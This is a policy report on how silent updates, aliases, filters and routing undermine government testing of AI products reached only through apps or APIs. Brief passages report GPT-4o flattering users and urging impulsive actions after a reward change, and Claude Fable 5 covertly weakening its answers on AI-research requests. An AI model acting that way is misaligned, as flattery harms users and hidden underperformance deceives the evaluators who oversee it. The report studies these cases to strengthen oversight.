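# Silent Model Updates and Version Drift in National Testing of AI Products

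## How governments test AI products they reach only through an app or an API

Several governments now have public bodies that test artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Singapore has an AI Safety Institute. An international network founded in November 2024 has ten members, including the European Union, Japan and Kenya. These bodies mostly test large language models and products that rely on them. A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing one word-piece at a time.

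How closely a government can examine an AI model depends on whether it has access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model processes information. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), uses the usual definitions of open and closed models. The developer of an open model releases its weights. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's own interface, such as a chat app, or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model on the company's computers and receive answers. Unless the developer grants more, a government testing a closed model has the same access as any paying customer. The company can change the model or the software around it at any time, often without notice, so a published test result may describe a system that nobody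 can use any more.

### The path of a request

When a person types a question into a chat app, or a program sends one through an API, the request goes to the provider, the company that runs the model and controls when it changes. A provider that runs other companies' models is called a host. The request includes the text, the name of a model and sometimes settings such as the temperature, which sets how random the choice of words is. An endpoint is one model name at one provider.

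Before the model receives a user's text, the provider's software may put hidden instructions in front of it, fetch documents to go with it, run a safety filter over it, and choose which machine, or even which model, will handle it. The model then calculates a probability for every possible next word-piece. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A second filter may then check the answer. All this software around the model's weights is called the serving stack, and the customer sees almost none of it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of model developers and hosts, found no provider in its sample whose API responses disclose how the provider routed a request.

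Even an unchanged endpoint does not always behave the same way. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) attribute some of the variation to the hardware processing other customers' requests in the same batch, and some to successive requests running on different chips. Testers therefore have to repeat questions and average the results.

The model name in a request can also affect which version is tested. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually with a date in its name. An alias is a general name that the provider can point at newer snapshots over time. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has offered the alias deepseek-chat continuously since May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions. Someone who put the same questions to that alias a year apart could have tested two different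 models. Pinning means requesting a named snapshot instead of the alias, so that the model should stay the same.

### A test from the customer's side

Suppose a ministry wants to know whether a chat assistant gives safe and correct answers, but the company will not give it access to its systems. The ministry picks an endpoint, sends it a fixed set of prompts, scores the answers and publishes a result, perhaps as a certificate. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the closest thing to a shared official manual for this work, though it mainly covers tests of what a model can do.

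The manual tells evaluators to write down what they want to measure and why before they choose a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. They then fix the protocol, which covers the wording of the prompts, the settings and the number of attempts per question. Some models do badly only because a prompt does not suit them, so evaluators may adjust the wording, using questions kept separate from those that are scored. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for this tuning and the other 20 to 30 per cent for the reported score. If a simple program cannot mark the answers, a second language model can judge them, provided that people check a sample of its verdicts. Evaluators do small trial runs before the full run, and they should report the score with a margin of error.

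Evaluators should record the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of their own code, along with the full logs. The network warns that different providers may serve the same model "with materially different capabilities", and that a change in a provider's configuration can degrade a model in ways that an overall score hides. To catch such problems, it recommends comparing results on a small exploratory set with scores published by the developer or others. This check is weak if evaluators use only the two to five items given as an example. A model whose accuracy had fallen from 90 to 70 per cent would still get all five items right about one time in six. The manual also puts this comparison at the start of the work and has no step for repeating the test later.

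### What the public programmes record

The network's first joint exercise, which it ran under its earlier name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, shows how much testers' own choices can change a score. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same three public benchmarks on Llama-3.1 405B, an open model. On school mathematics problems, the US team measured 96.4 per cent and Singapore 89.9. The teams exchanged code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer and how long an answer it allowed. Singapore's figure then rose to 96.2. The teams listed model version, numerical precision and hosting among the other choices that can change a score, but did not publish which host each team had used.

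The network's third exercise tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and on a separate set of cybersecurity tests. In the fraud and leak tests, the best safety pass rate in any language was about 57 per cent for "Model A" and 35 per cent for "Model B", according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a short account of the same work. Model A has closed weights and Model B has open weights, but readers are not told which products they are. The anonymity is reasonable because the participants' stated aim was to improve their methods, but it means that nobody can use either figure to judge a product on sale.

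Singapore has gone furthest towards testing products in the everyday sense. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit arm of its media and technology regulator, began pairing organisations that use generative AI with specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* requires that the application be live or about to go live, that the tester be an outsider, and that the test cover the whole application, not just the underlying model. The pilot produced 17 case studies, and Singapore has continued it since July 2025 as the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Testing the whole application is surely right if the aim is to protect the people who use it. But it also means that a second party can change what is being tested, since the firm that runs a hospital's assistant, for example, may rent the model from another company. The rules do not require the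 tester to identify which model snapshot the application uses.

CAISI publishes the most detail about how it reached each model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud APIs. They downloaded the weights of the Chinese models and ran them on cloud servers that CAISI controlled. The assessment lists the US models under product names such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, without a dated snapshot. "GPT-5.5" also refers to different systems in different charts. To measure the US models' maximum capabilities, CAISI used versions with the system-level safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. To test the safeguards, it used the public configuration. CAISI explains this in an appendix, but a reader who sees only the headline score will attribute it to the public product.

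CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open model, on hardware of its own choosing that spring. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four days before the planned deadline for releasing that model's weights. The two agencies do not say how they accessed Kimi K3, only that its "hosting setup" limited them to a selection of cyber tests. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark.

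| Test | Name given for the model | Date given | Access given |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first joint exercise | Llama-3.1 405B | October to November 2024 | Open model, no host named |
| UK AISI and partners, third joint exercise | Model A to Model F | No dates for the runs | Open and closed weights, no host named |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Product name and reasoning level | April 2026 | Servers run by CAISI for DeepSeek; no route given for US models |
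| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Product name, with numerical precision for GLM-5.2 | Report dated 8 July 2026, no dates for the runs | Servers run by CAISI for Chinese models; cloud APIs for US models |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | Product name | Published 23 July 2026, updated 12 August | None |

None of the five publications in the table gives a period for which its result holds, though perhaps this shouldn't be expected of research reports, which are not licences. The missing run dates matter more for the models that CAISI reached through an API, because the query date is part of what identifies the model tested. The GLM-5.2 report has a cover date of 8 July but includes a stock market value from 17 July, so even the cover date needs some care.

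### Weights that the tester holds

Version drift is much less of a problem when testers can download a model's weights. They can store the weights and run the same model again next year with the same software and settings, so any difference in the score must come from the test or from chance.

CAISI has published two different scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known software flaws. Its GLM-5.2 report gives 21.4 per cent, with a margin of 0.9, while its Kimi K3 assessment, published about two weeks later, gives 24 per cent. Neither publication explains the difference. If both scores come from the downloaded weights, the likely cause is a change in the test setup, and CAISI could settle the matter by running the same weights again. If GLM-5.2 had been a closed model behind an API, a change by the provider would have been an equally good explanation,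 and a rerun could not have ruled it out.

Even testers who hold a model's weights can't be sure what customers get, because many people use an open model through its developer's app or API, or through another host, and each has its own serving stack. CAISI warns that tests through those services may give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations". It ran GLM-5.2 at a reduced numerical precision because that "seems to be" the version Z.ai serves, and it added no outside safety filters, to match what someone running the model at home would have. The results are therefore reliable for the weights as CAISI ran them, but only an informed guess about Z.ai's own service. UK AISI plans to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as earlier open models once the weights are public, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

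### The item tested and the item sold

Every product certificate rests on the assumption that the item tested is the same as the item sold. An inspector who approves one kettle is vouching for the others of that model, and can keep the approved one for comparison. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) writes that the result of an AI audit likewise depends on the name the auditor used still referring to the same system. That is mostly true when an organisation runs its own model, but when a provider runs it, Facchini argues, the result is only "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object". Rules can still accept such a claim long after its date. In New York City, for example, a bias audit of a hiring tool serves as evidence for up to a year.

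The assumption can fail in two ways, which Facchini calls version drift and product drift. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it delivers the model, for instance by adjusting a safety filter or a default setting. In product drift, the provider replaces the model behind the name, withdraws it, or redirects requests to another model.

Both kinds of drift can be silent or announced. Abraham and Bucknall's working definition of a silent update is a change in the system or its behaviour that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and a date. DeepSeek recorded in its public changelog that deepseek-chat had moved to a new model, so that upgrade was announced product drift. If a provider tightens a safety filter overnight without announcing it, that is version drift and also a silent update. Both changes make old test results equally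 unreliable, but only the announced one gives testers a reason to check again.

A chain of custody would let outsiders check whether a test result still applies, by linking the model that was tested to the one the provider now serves. Police keep such a record for physical evidence, so that a court can confirm that the sample in the laboratory is the one from the scene. Abraham and Bucknall looked for an equivalent among nine developers with public APIs. Most published plenty of safety test results, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in use was the one tested.

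Suppose a ministry tests its chat assistant on Monday and issues a certificate on Tuesday, and the provider changes the model on Wednesday without telling anyone. The certificate is still accurate for the system tested on Monday, but it may not apply to the one people use on Thursday.

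## What providers change behind an unchanged model name

The provider in that example could have changed any of several things on the Wednesday, most of them outside the model itself. Abraham and Bucknall sort these changes into three layers. The model layer consists of the weights and the precision at which the provider stores them. The system layer includes hidden instructions, safety filters, search, tools, routing and the amount of computation the model may use for an answer. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chat app and its API. A tester who has only the app or the API sees the combined effect of whatever changed.

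### Weights

A provider changes a model's weights by training it further. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI put a retrained version of GPT-4o into its chat app, ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, all under the same name.

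In this kind of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and highly rated answers become more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. It had also made several other changes that each looked beneficial. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

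OpenAI's own tests missed the problem. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations specifically measured flattery. The model would probably also have passed a government test that didn't measure it. OpenAI rewrote the hidden instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Someone who tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT every day could have met four configurations in under a week: the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and the old one again.

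On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek replaced the preview of its V4-Flash model with a retrained version of the same size and design, according to its *Change Log*. Developers kept using the name deepseek-v4-flash. DeepSeek updated only the API that day, not its chat app, so results from an API test in August would not have applied to the app.

### Numerical precision

A provider can round a model's weights to save memory (quantization). A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 50 at four bits, so the provider needs fewer chips to run it. The rounding slightly changes the probability of every possible next word or part of a word. Most answers stay the same, but where two words were almost equally likely, the model may now choose the other one and continue the answer from there. A tester might see a slightly lower score, which is hard to distinguish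 from chance variation.

There is less direct evidence about this layer than about the others. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that providers might quietly quantize models to cut costs, but their monitoring cannot confirm this because it detects that an endpoint has changed without identifying the cause. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI states the precision of each model. It lists OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in the MXFP4 format, while another host, Groq, serves the same weights without stating a precision.

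### Hidden instructions and default settings

The system prompt is the hidden instructions placed before a conversation. Rewriting it requires no training, so it is among the quickest ways to change a model's behaviour. Providers sometimes rewrite it for mundane reasons, such as keeping the model up to date. In August, the software developer Willison (2026) quoted a system prompt for Anthropic's Claude that included information about events in June, which were too recent for the model's training data.

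Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a modified system prompt with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs there. xAI blamed two on employees and one on a bad update. In February the chatbot briefly censored certain sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa. xAI said the person had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, as Neowin reported, and it began publishing Grok's prompts. The May change was to the prompt of the bot on X, so a tester using xAI's API would probably have noticed nothing.

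An edit meant to improve a product can also make it worse. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its programming tool, Claude Code, that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. The company's newest model tended to be wordy, and several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality from the instruction. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

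Anthropic had made two other changes to Claude Code that spring. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before answering, because long waits had made the program appear frozen. It restored the old default on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March, to save money and time, it began clearing the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made the software clear the reasoning again at every later turn, so the model kept losing the record of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

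These changes reached different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. None of the changes affected the API, so a government testing Claude through it would have missed the problems in the product that programmers were using.

Providers can also take settings away from testers. In July 2026 Google deprecated the temperature setting in its Gemini API, meaning it advised developers to stop using it. An evaluator whose protocol fixes the temperature may therefore be unable to repeat the test exactly.

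### Safety filters

Many safety filters are small AI systems, called classifiers, that read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. They are separate from the model's weights, so a company can sell one model with different filters under different names. Anthropic did this on 9 June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected cyber defenders. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* describes the safeguards as a layer that Anthropic applies when the model runs.

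Three days later the US government put export controls on both models, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. It brought Fable 5 back on 1 July with a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocked requests would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would see a notice. Anthropic mentions no change to the weights. But the new classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often, so a programming test run in early June could give a different result in July, with some answers coming from Opus 4.8.

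Anthropic loosened another filter five weeks later. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier, introduced on 7 August, diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model in the company's own tests. If a health ministry had asked 100 medical questions in July and the filter had diverted 40, it would divert about six at the new rate when the ministry repeated the test. The ministry would have graded two different mixtures of models under the name Fable 5, even if neither model had changed.

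Those diversions came with a notice, but at its launch Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users could not see. If the system detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, it deliberately weakened its answers. Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, which describes its safety testing, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. That tiny share could still include a large part of a government test of how well a model does AI research, and evaluators who had not read the system card could have mistaken the restriction for a lack of ability. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the day after the launch the company apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

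A host may also add its own filter. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service by default applies a content filter to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's own API does not have.

### Search, tools and routing

Many chat apps search the web or read files before they answer. When an app searches, its answer depends partly on the results, which change daily even if the provider changes nothing. DeepSeek's app has long combined its model with web search, file reading and safety checks, but DeepSeek opened the full set to API developers only on 13 November 2026. Developers have to switch these features on, and an API test run with them off leaves out much of what the app does.

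Providers can also add tools to a model without changing its name. On 1 September 2026, Google gave three existing Gemini models the ability to request the transcript, images or sound they need from a video instead of processing the whole recording. This can use up to 88 per cent fewer tokens on long videos. Video tests from August and September may therefore measure different procedures.

Fable 5's fallback to an Opus model is an example of routing, and Anthropic described it openly. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that some providers may also switch to lighter models at busy times, or serve different variants depending on the question. If so, results from a test at night might not hold at midday. Anthropic, however, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

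### Software and hardware

Anthropic made that statement while explaining three bugs that had worsened Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. The company runs Claude on several kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs, and each kind needs its own software. InfoQ (2025) reported that the first bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second bug, a wrong setting on TPU servers, corrupted the text of answers from three models for between four and nine days. The third, a fault in a compiler (the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip), affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

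Anthropic had not decided to change the models, and the weights were fine. The bugs caused different errors on different machines and models, so the complaints pointed to no single cause. The routing fault was particularly awkward for testing, because a user whose request had gone to a wrong server tended to be sent there again. One tester could have seen repeated failures while another saw none. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs remained undetected for weeks. A duty to announce changes in advance would not have helped, since Anthropic did not know about the bugs.

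### New models under old names

Apart from retraining, all the changes so far leave the same model in place. In product drift, the provider replaces it with another model. The alias deepseek-chat, for example, went through ten documented releases between 17 May 2024 and 1 December 2025. They came about nine weeks apart on average, but the gaps ranged from one week to five months, so a tester could not have planned around the releases.

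For a short time, the name deepseek-chat referred to two models. DeepSeek moved it to V3.2-Exp on 29 September 2025 but kept the previous version at a temporary web address until 15 October so that developers could compare the two. DeepSeek's *V3.1-Terminus Comparison Testing* shows developers also using the name deepseek-chat at that address. An evaluator who recorded the name and date but not the address could not have known which model answered.

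DeepSeek moved the alias again in April 2026, to V4-Flash, and set 24 July as the alias's retirement date. The models behind its newer names have also changed. It launched deepseek-v4-flash in April and retrained the model in July, as described above. On 10 September it retired that model and routed the name to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture, so the name had covered three models in under five months. On 17 October DeepSeek upgraded the model behind another name, deepseek-flash, and the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, rose from 36.8 to 42.6 per cent.

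Google's redirects are more surprising, because the model names contain version numbers. Google released gemini-3.7-flash for general use on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, it began automatically routing requests for that model to gemini-3.8-flash, and requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives scores of 81.6 per cent for gemini-3.7-flash and 90.8 per cent for gemini-3.8-flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks, though the two are almost level on Humanity's Last Exam.

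In February 2026, Google warned that it would shut down gemini-3-pro-preview on 9 March. On that day, it pointed the name to gemini-3.1-pro-preview. A tester relying on an error message to signal the shutdown would have kept collecting answers, which now came from the successor.

Google has also kept some older models running without letting new customers use them. Since 18 September 2026, it has limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. A ministry that opened an account in October could be unable to test a model that existing products still rely on.

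### Why providers don't wait

Providers often have good reasons to act quickly. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions within days of releasing the flattering version, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Making the company wait for an official retest would have prolonged the harm. Waiting would also prolong the harm from a newly found way around a filter. Anthropic says it will start applying preliminary fixes for the most severe kind as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

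Updates also let a company launch with strict safeguards and relax them later. Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months. If every adjustment required a new certificate, companies might launch with looser filters to avoid recertifying later.

Cost is a weaker reason to rush an update. Quantization and more efficient software can make a service cheaper or faster, and customers benefit if the quality holds. But delaying such a change by a week for testing harms nobody. Facchini adds that providers compete on capability and cost, so they always have a reason to retrain, redirect and retire models. A government therefore can't treat these updates as rare emergencies.

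None of this requires secrecy. A provider could publish the date of a change and the part it affected without revealing how a new filter works. That would answer the best argument for secrecy, which is that details of the filter might help attackers get round it. The redeployment of Fable 5 also suggests that outside testing need not take long. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and the process from suspension to the lifting of export controls took 18 days. Fable 5 was offline throughout, though, so nobody had to decide whether to leave a flawed filter in service during the tests.

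### What users were told

| Change | When it took effect | When and where the company explained it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o retrained | 24 to 25 April 2025 | Limited release notes; full account on OpenAI's website on 2 May |
| Grok's system prompt | 14 May 2025 | Post by xAI on X, dated 16 May |
| Claude infrastructure bugs | August to early September 2025 | Anthropic's website, by 17 September |
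| Claude Code, lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | Message inside the product |
| Claude Code, memory bug and length limit | 26 March and 16 April 2026 | Anthropic's website, after it had fixed both |
| Fable 5, new cybersecurity filter | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic's website, 30 June |
| Fable 5, new biology filter | 7 August 2026 | Anthropic's website, same day |
| deepseek-chat, ten releases | 17 May 2024 to 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek's change log, a dated entry for each |
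| gemini-3.7-flash redirected | 8 October 2026 | Google's change log, same day |

The companies documented planned replacements of whole models fairly well, though usually on the day they happened. They explained faults, and most of the adjustments that failed, only afterwards. The exception in the table is the lower default effort in Claude Code, which Anthropic explained to users when it made the change. Abraham and Bucknall found the same imbalance across nine developers. Eight of them keep a public change log, but the logs cover launches and prices much more consistently than changes in the behaviour of existing models.

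OpenAI says it did not proactively announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. It based that expectation on the same review in which it missed the flattery. A provider that announces only the changes it considers important will not announce those it wrongly considers minor, which are the ones outside testers most need to know about. OpenAI has since promised to announce subtle updates to ChatGPT's models too.

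Google announced the redirect of gemini-3.7-flash in the change log, naming the new model and giving the date, so this was not a silent update. But a tester who sent the same questions to that name on 7 and 9 October, and read only the answers, would have had no notice from Google that a different model had written the second set.

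## What a version name tells a tester

An API normally returns a field that names the model along with its answer. That field and the name in the request are most of what a tester has for identifying the system that answered. A ministry can record both, but it should know that they are the provider's own statements.

A customer can learn from an alias only that this is the model the provider currently wants people to get under that name, which may not be the newest one. OpenAI released a new snapshot of a small voice model on 15 December 2025, but according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the alias gpt-realtime-mini did not move to it until 13 January. Anyone who tested the alias during those four weeks was still testing the October version.

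A dated snapshot name, such as gpt-realtime-mini-2025-12-15, is a stronger statement. The provider uses it to identify one version and commits, with varying firmness, not to change that version.

When a program requests a model by an alias, the model field in the response sometimes gives the dated name of the snapshot behind that alias. But the provider's own software fills in the field, and Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that offers a public way to check it against the weights, hidden instructions and filters in use. Answers can also get worse while the name stays correct, as happened during Anthropic's routing fault in August 2025.

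### What providers promise about a fixed name

OpenAI makes the broadest promise. It tells customers in *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for a model it released in September 2026, that snapshots let them lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". Read literally, that promise covers the filters and the serving software as well as the weights. But the only snapshot on the page is gpt-6-astra, which has no date. If OpenAI changed something behind that name, a tester's records would show the same version name before and after the change.

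OpenAI has previously changed how models behave while keeping their undated names. It released gpt-6-sol and gpt-6-luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed a fault in how they processed images, kept both names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. An image test finished on 24 September therefore applied to a system that existed for only three days. When OpenAI fixed a smaller image fault in GPT-5.4 in March, it told customers they didn't need to do anything. In February it made GPT-5.2 about 40 per cent faster by changing the serving software. It said the weights were unchanged, but the answers may still have changed. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired models, defines "legacy" models as those that no longer receive updates, which seems to imply that other models may receive them.

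Anthropic's promise is narrower but more precise. Its *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company does not update "the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". The promise excludes the infrastructure around the model, such as the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (which picks each next word-piece). Anthropic tells customers that if they notice a difference under a stable name, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. Under this wording, a change like the loosening of Fable 5's biology filter would not break the promise.

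Anthropic's names are also easy to misread. Since its 4.6 generation, it has left the date out of snapshot names, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of the older model. At OpenAI, gpt-5.6 is an alias that points to gpt-5.6-sol, but gpt-6-astra is listed as a snapshot. A government protocol that required a date in the name would reject some fixed snapshots, and one that accepted any name with a version number would let in some aliases. Testers therefore have to look up the naming rules for each provider, and probably for each model generation.

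Google is the most cautious of the three, writing that "Stable models usually don't change". Its example of a stable name is gemini-3.5-flash, one of the two names it began redirecting to newer models on 8 October 2026. Google also has "latest" names, which it switches with every new release after emailing customers. Google Cloud's *model versions* describes a similar alias that "always points to the latest stable model". Testers can expect these aliases to move. The word "usually" is more of a problem, because a tester can't tell from it when a stable model will change.

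### Scoring the public record

Abraham and Bucknall set out to measure how much an outsider can learn from these names. Their Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine developers with public APIs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate). It has 29 questions in seven groups: version names, change logs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement of models, safety evaluations, reproducibility, and support for outside monitoring. Four more questions apply only to hosts.

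One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source, a date and a passage for each score. The evidence has more than 270 entries. A co-author then checked whether it supported the scores but did not rescore the providers, so there is no measure of how often two raters would agree. Where no provider met a criterion, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result, so these findings are among the more dependable.

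| What an outsider can find | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results expressed in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| A documented name that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to link an API response to a published evaluation | 0 of 9 |
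| A usage policy tied to a particular model version | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

The total scores are less informative, because they combine quite different things. OpenAI came first with 23 points out of 37 and Meta last with 8, and the average was 16.4. Cohere got 22, but two questions about chatbots did not apply to it, so its share of the available points was slightly higher than OpenAI's.

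Mistral and DeepSeek scored zero on all seven questions about safety evaluations. But of the seven companies with a chatbot, only Mistral recorded the chatbot's model updates in its developer change log.

Anthropic earned the partial credit for naming what it tested. Its safety report on Claude Opus 4.7 says the company ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. But for some dangerous capabilities, it reports the highest score from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. That is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but the score may not describe the model customers get.

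Anthropic gets a zero for linking a response to an evaluation because Abraham and Bucknall require that an outsider be able to verify that the weights, instructions and filters behind the response match those in the safety report. One could object that this is too harsh, since a customer can request claude-opus-4-7, find the report of the same name, and read there that Anthropic tested the released version. Most people would call that a link, and it is probably good enough for a company choosing a chatbot. A regulator that relies on the test results to approve a product has more reason to insist on the stricter standard, since otherwise it is taking the company's word for what it is meant to check.

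The scorecard measures what a provider discloses, so a low score is not evidence of misconduct. A company may keep excellent internal records of which snapshot it tested without disclosing them. Meta's API was in preview or behind a waiting list for parts of the study, so some of Meta's scores rest on documents alone. The researchers marked what they could not determine as unknown.

Six hosts met three of the four criteria for hosts, and Fireworks AI met two. The hosts fell short mainly in what they disclosed about numerical precision and the original developer's changes.

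### GPT-5 as an example

To see whether a safety report still applies to a served model, Abraham and Bucknall asked whether the report names a unique version, whether outsiders can still reach that version through the API, and whether the report gives enough detail for others to repeat the tests. GPT-5 is one of the best documented models in their sample, but its report doesn't name a unique version.

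OpenAI published a forty-page safety report on GPT-5, with scores by category of harm for several variants. The report calls the main variants gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while an API customer could request gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report does not specify which dated snapshot produced its scores, and Abraham and Bucknall found no other public document that links the names. OpenAI's usage policies apply to the whole service, so an outsider also cannot tell which version of the policies was in force for the model that OpenAI tested.

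In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, researchers asked for a dated snapshot of gpt-5-main, which they described as the fast variant that does not reason at length. If gpt-5-main had no dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07 was presumably the thinking variant. But a forum post is weak support for an official finding, and the inference does not show whether OpenAI ran its safety tests on exactly the weights it released.

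The researchers asked only for a snapshot whose behaviour would not change after they published their results, and they accepted that OpenAI would keep its hidden instructions secret. As an alternative, they suggested a way to pin gpt-5-chat-latest, the chat version in the API. OpenAI shut that model down on 23 July 2026 and plans to shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 11 December. After that, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to compare the model with its safety report, except perhaps customers who arrange dedicated capacity.

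### The app and the API

None of the seven companies with a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. Abraham and Bucknall did not accept a general label such as "GPT-5", because it covers several versions. The app's hidden instructions and filters may also differ from the API's, so a government that has tested an API cannot conclude that the app of the same name would pass the same test, even on the same day.

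OpenAI comes closest to closing the gap between app and API, with the API name chat-latest. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes this as the latest "Instant" model used in ChatGPT and warns that the company will update it regularly. The page repeats the sentence about locking in a version for consistent behaviour, but the only name it lists is chat-latest. A tester can therefore query roughly the model that the app uses, but can't keep it from changing. OpenAI introduced the name on 5 May 2026 and issued new versions on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records another on 24 November.

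OpenAI has also changed its description of chat-latest. In May and June, it described chat-latest as the Instant model currently used in ChatGPT. Since August, it has described it as the latest model available to certain paying customers, at first Plus and Pro subscribers and later business users too. People who use ChatGPT for free may be getting a different model. OpenAI (2026) announced in its July ChatGPT release notes that GPT-5.6 Sol would go to eligible paid plans, but not to people who were on the Free and Go plans or not logged in. "ChatGPT" is thus the name of several products, and a consumer protection agency may well be most concerned with the free one.

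The app can be ahead of the API or behind it. A 2025 reply in *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, another thread on the developer forum, explains that ChatGPT was using a version of GPT-4o updated that week. The API alias gpt-4o still pointed to a snapshot from August 2024. Anyone testing gpt-4o through the API then would have graded a model several months older than the one the public was using. With DeepSeek's V4-Flash in July 2026, the app was behind because the company updated only the API.

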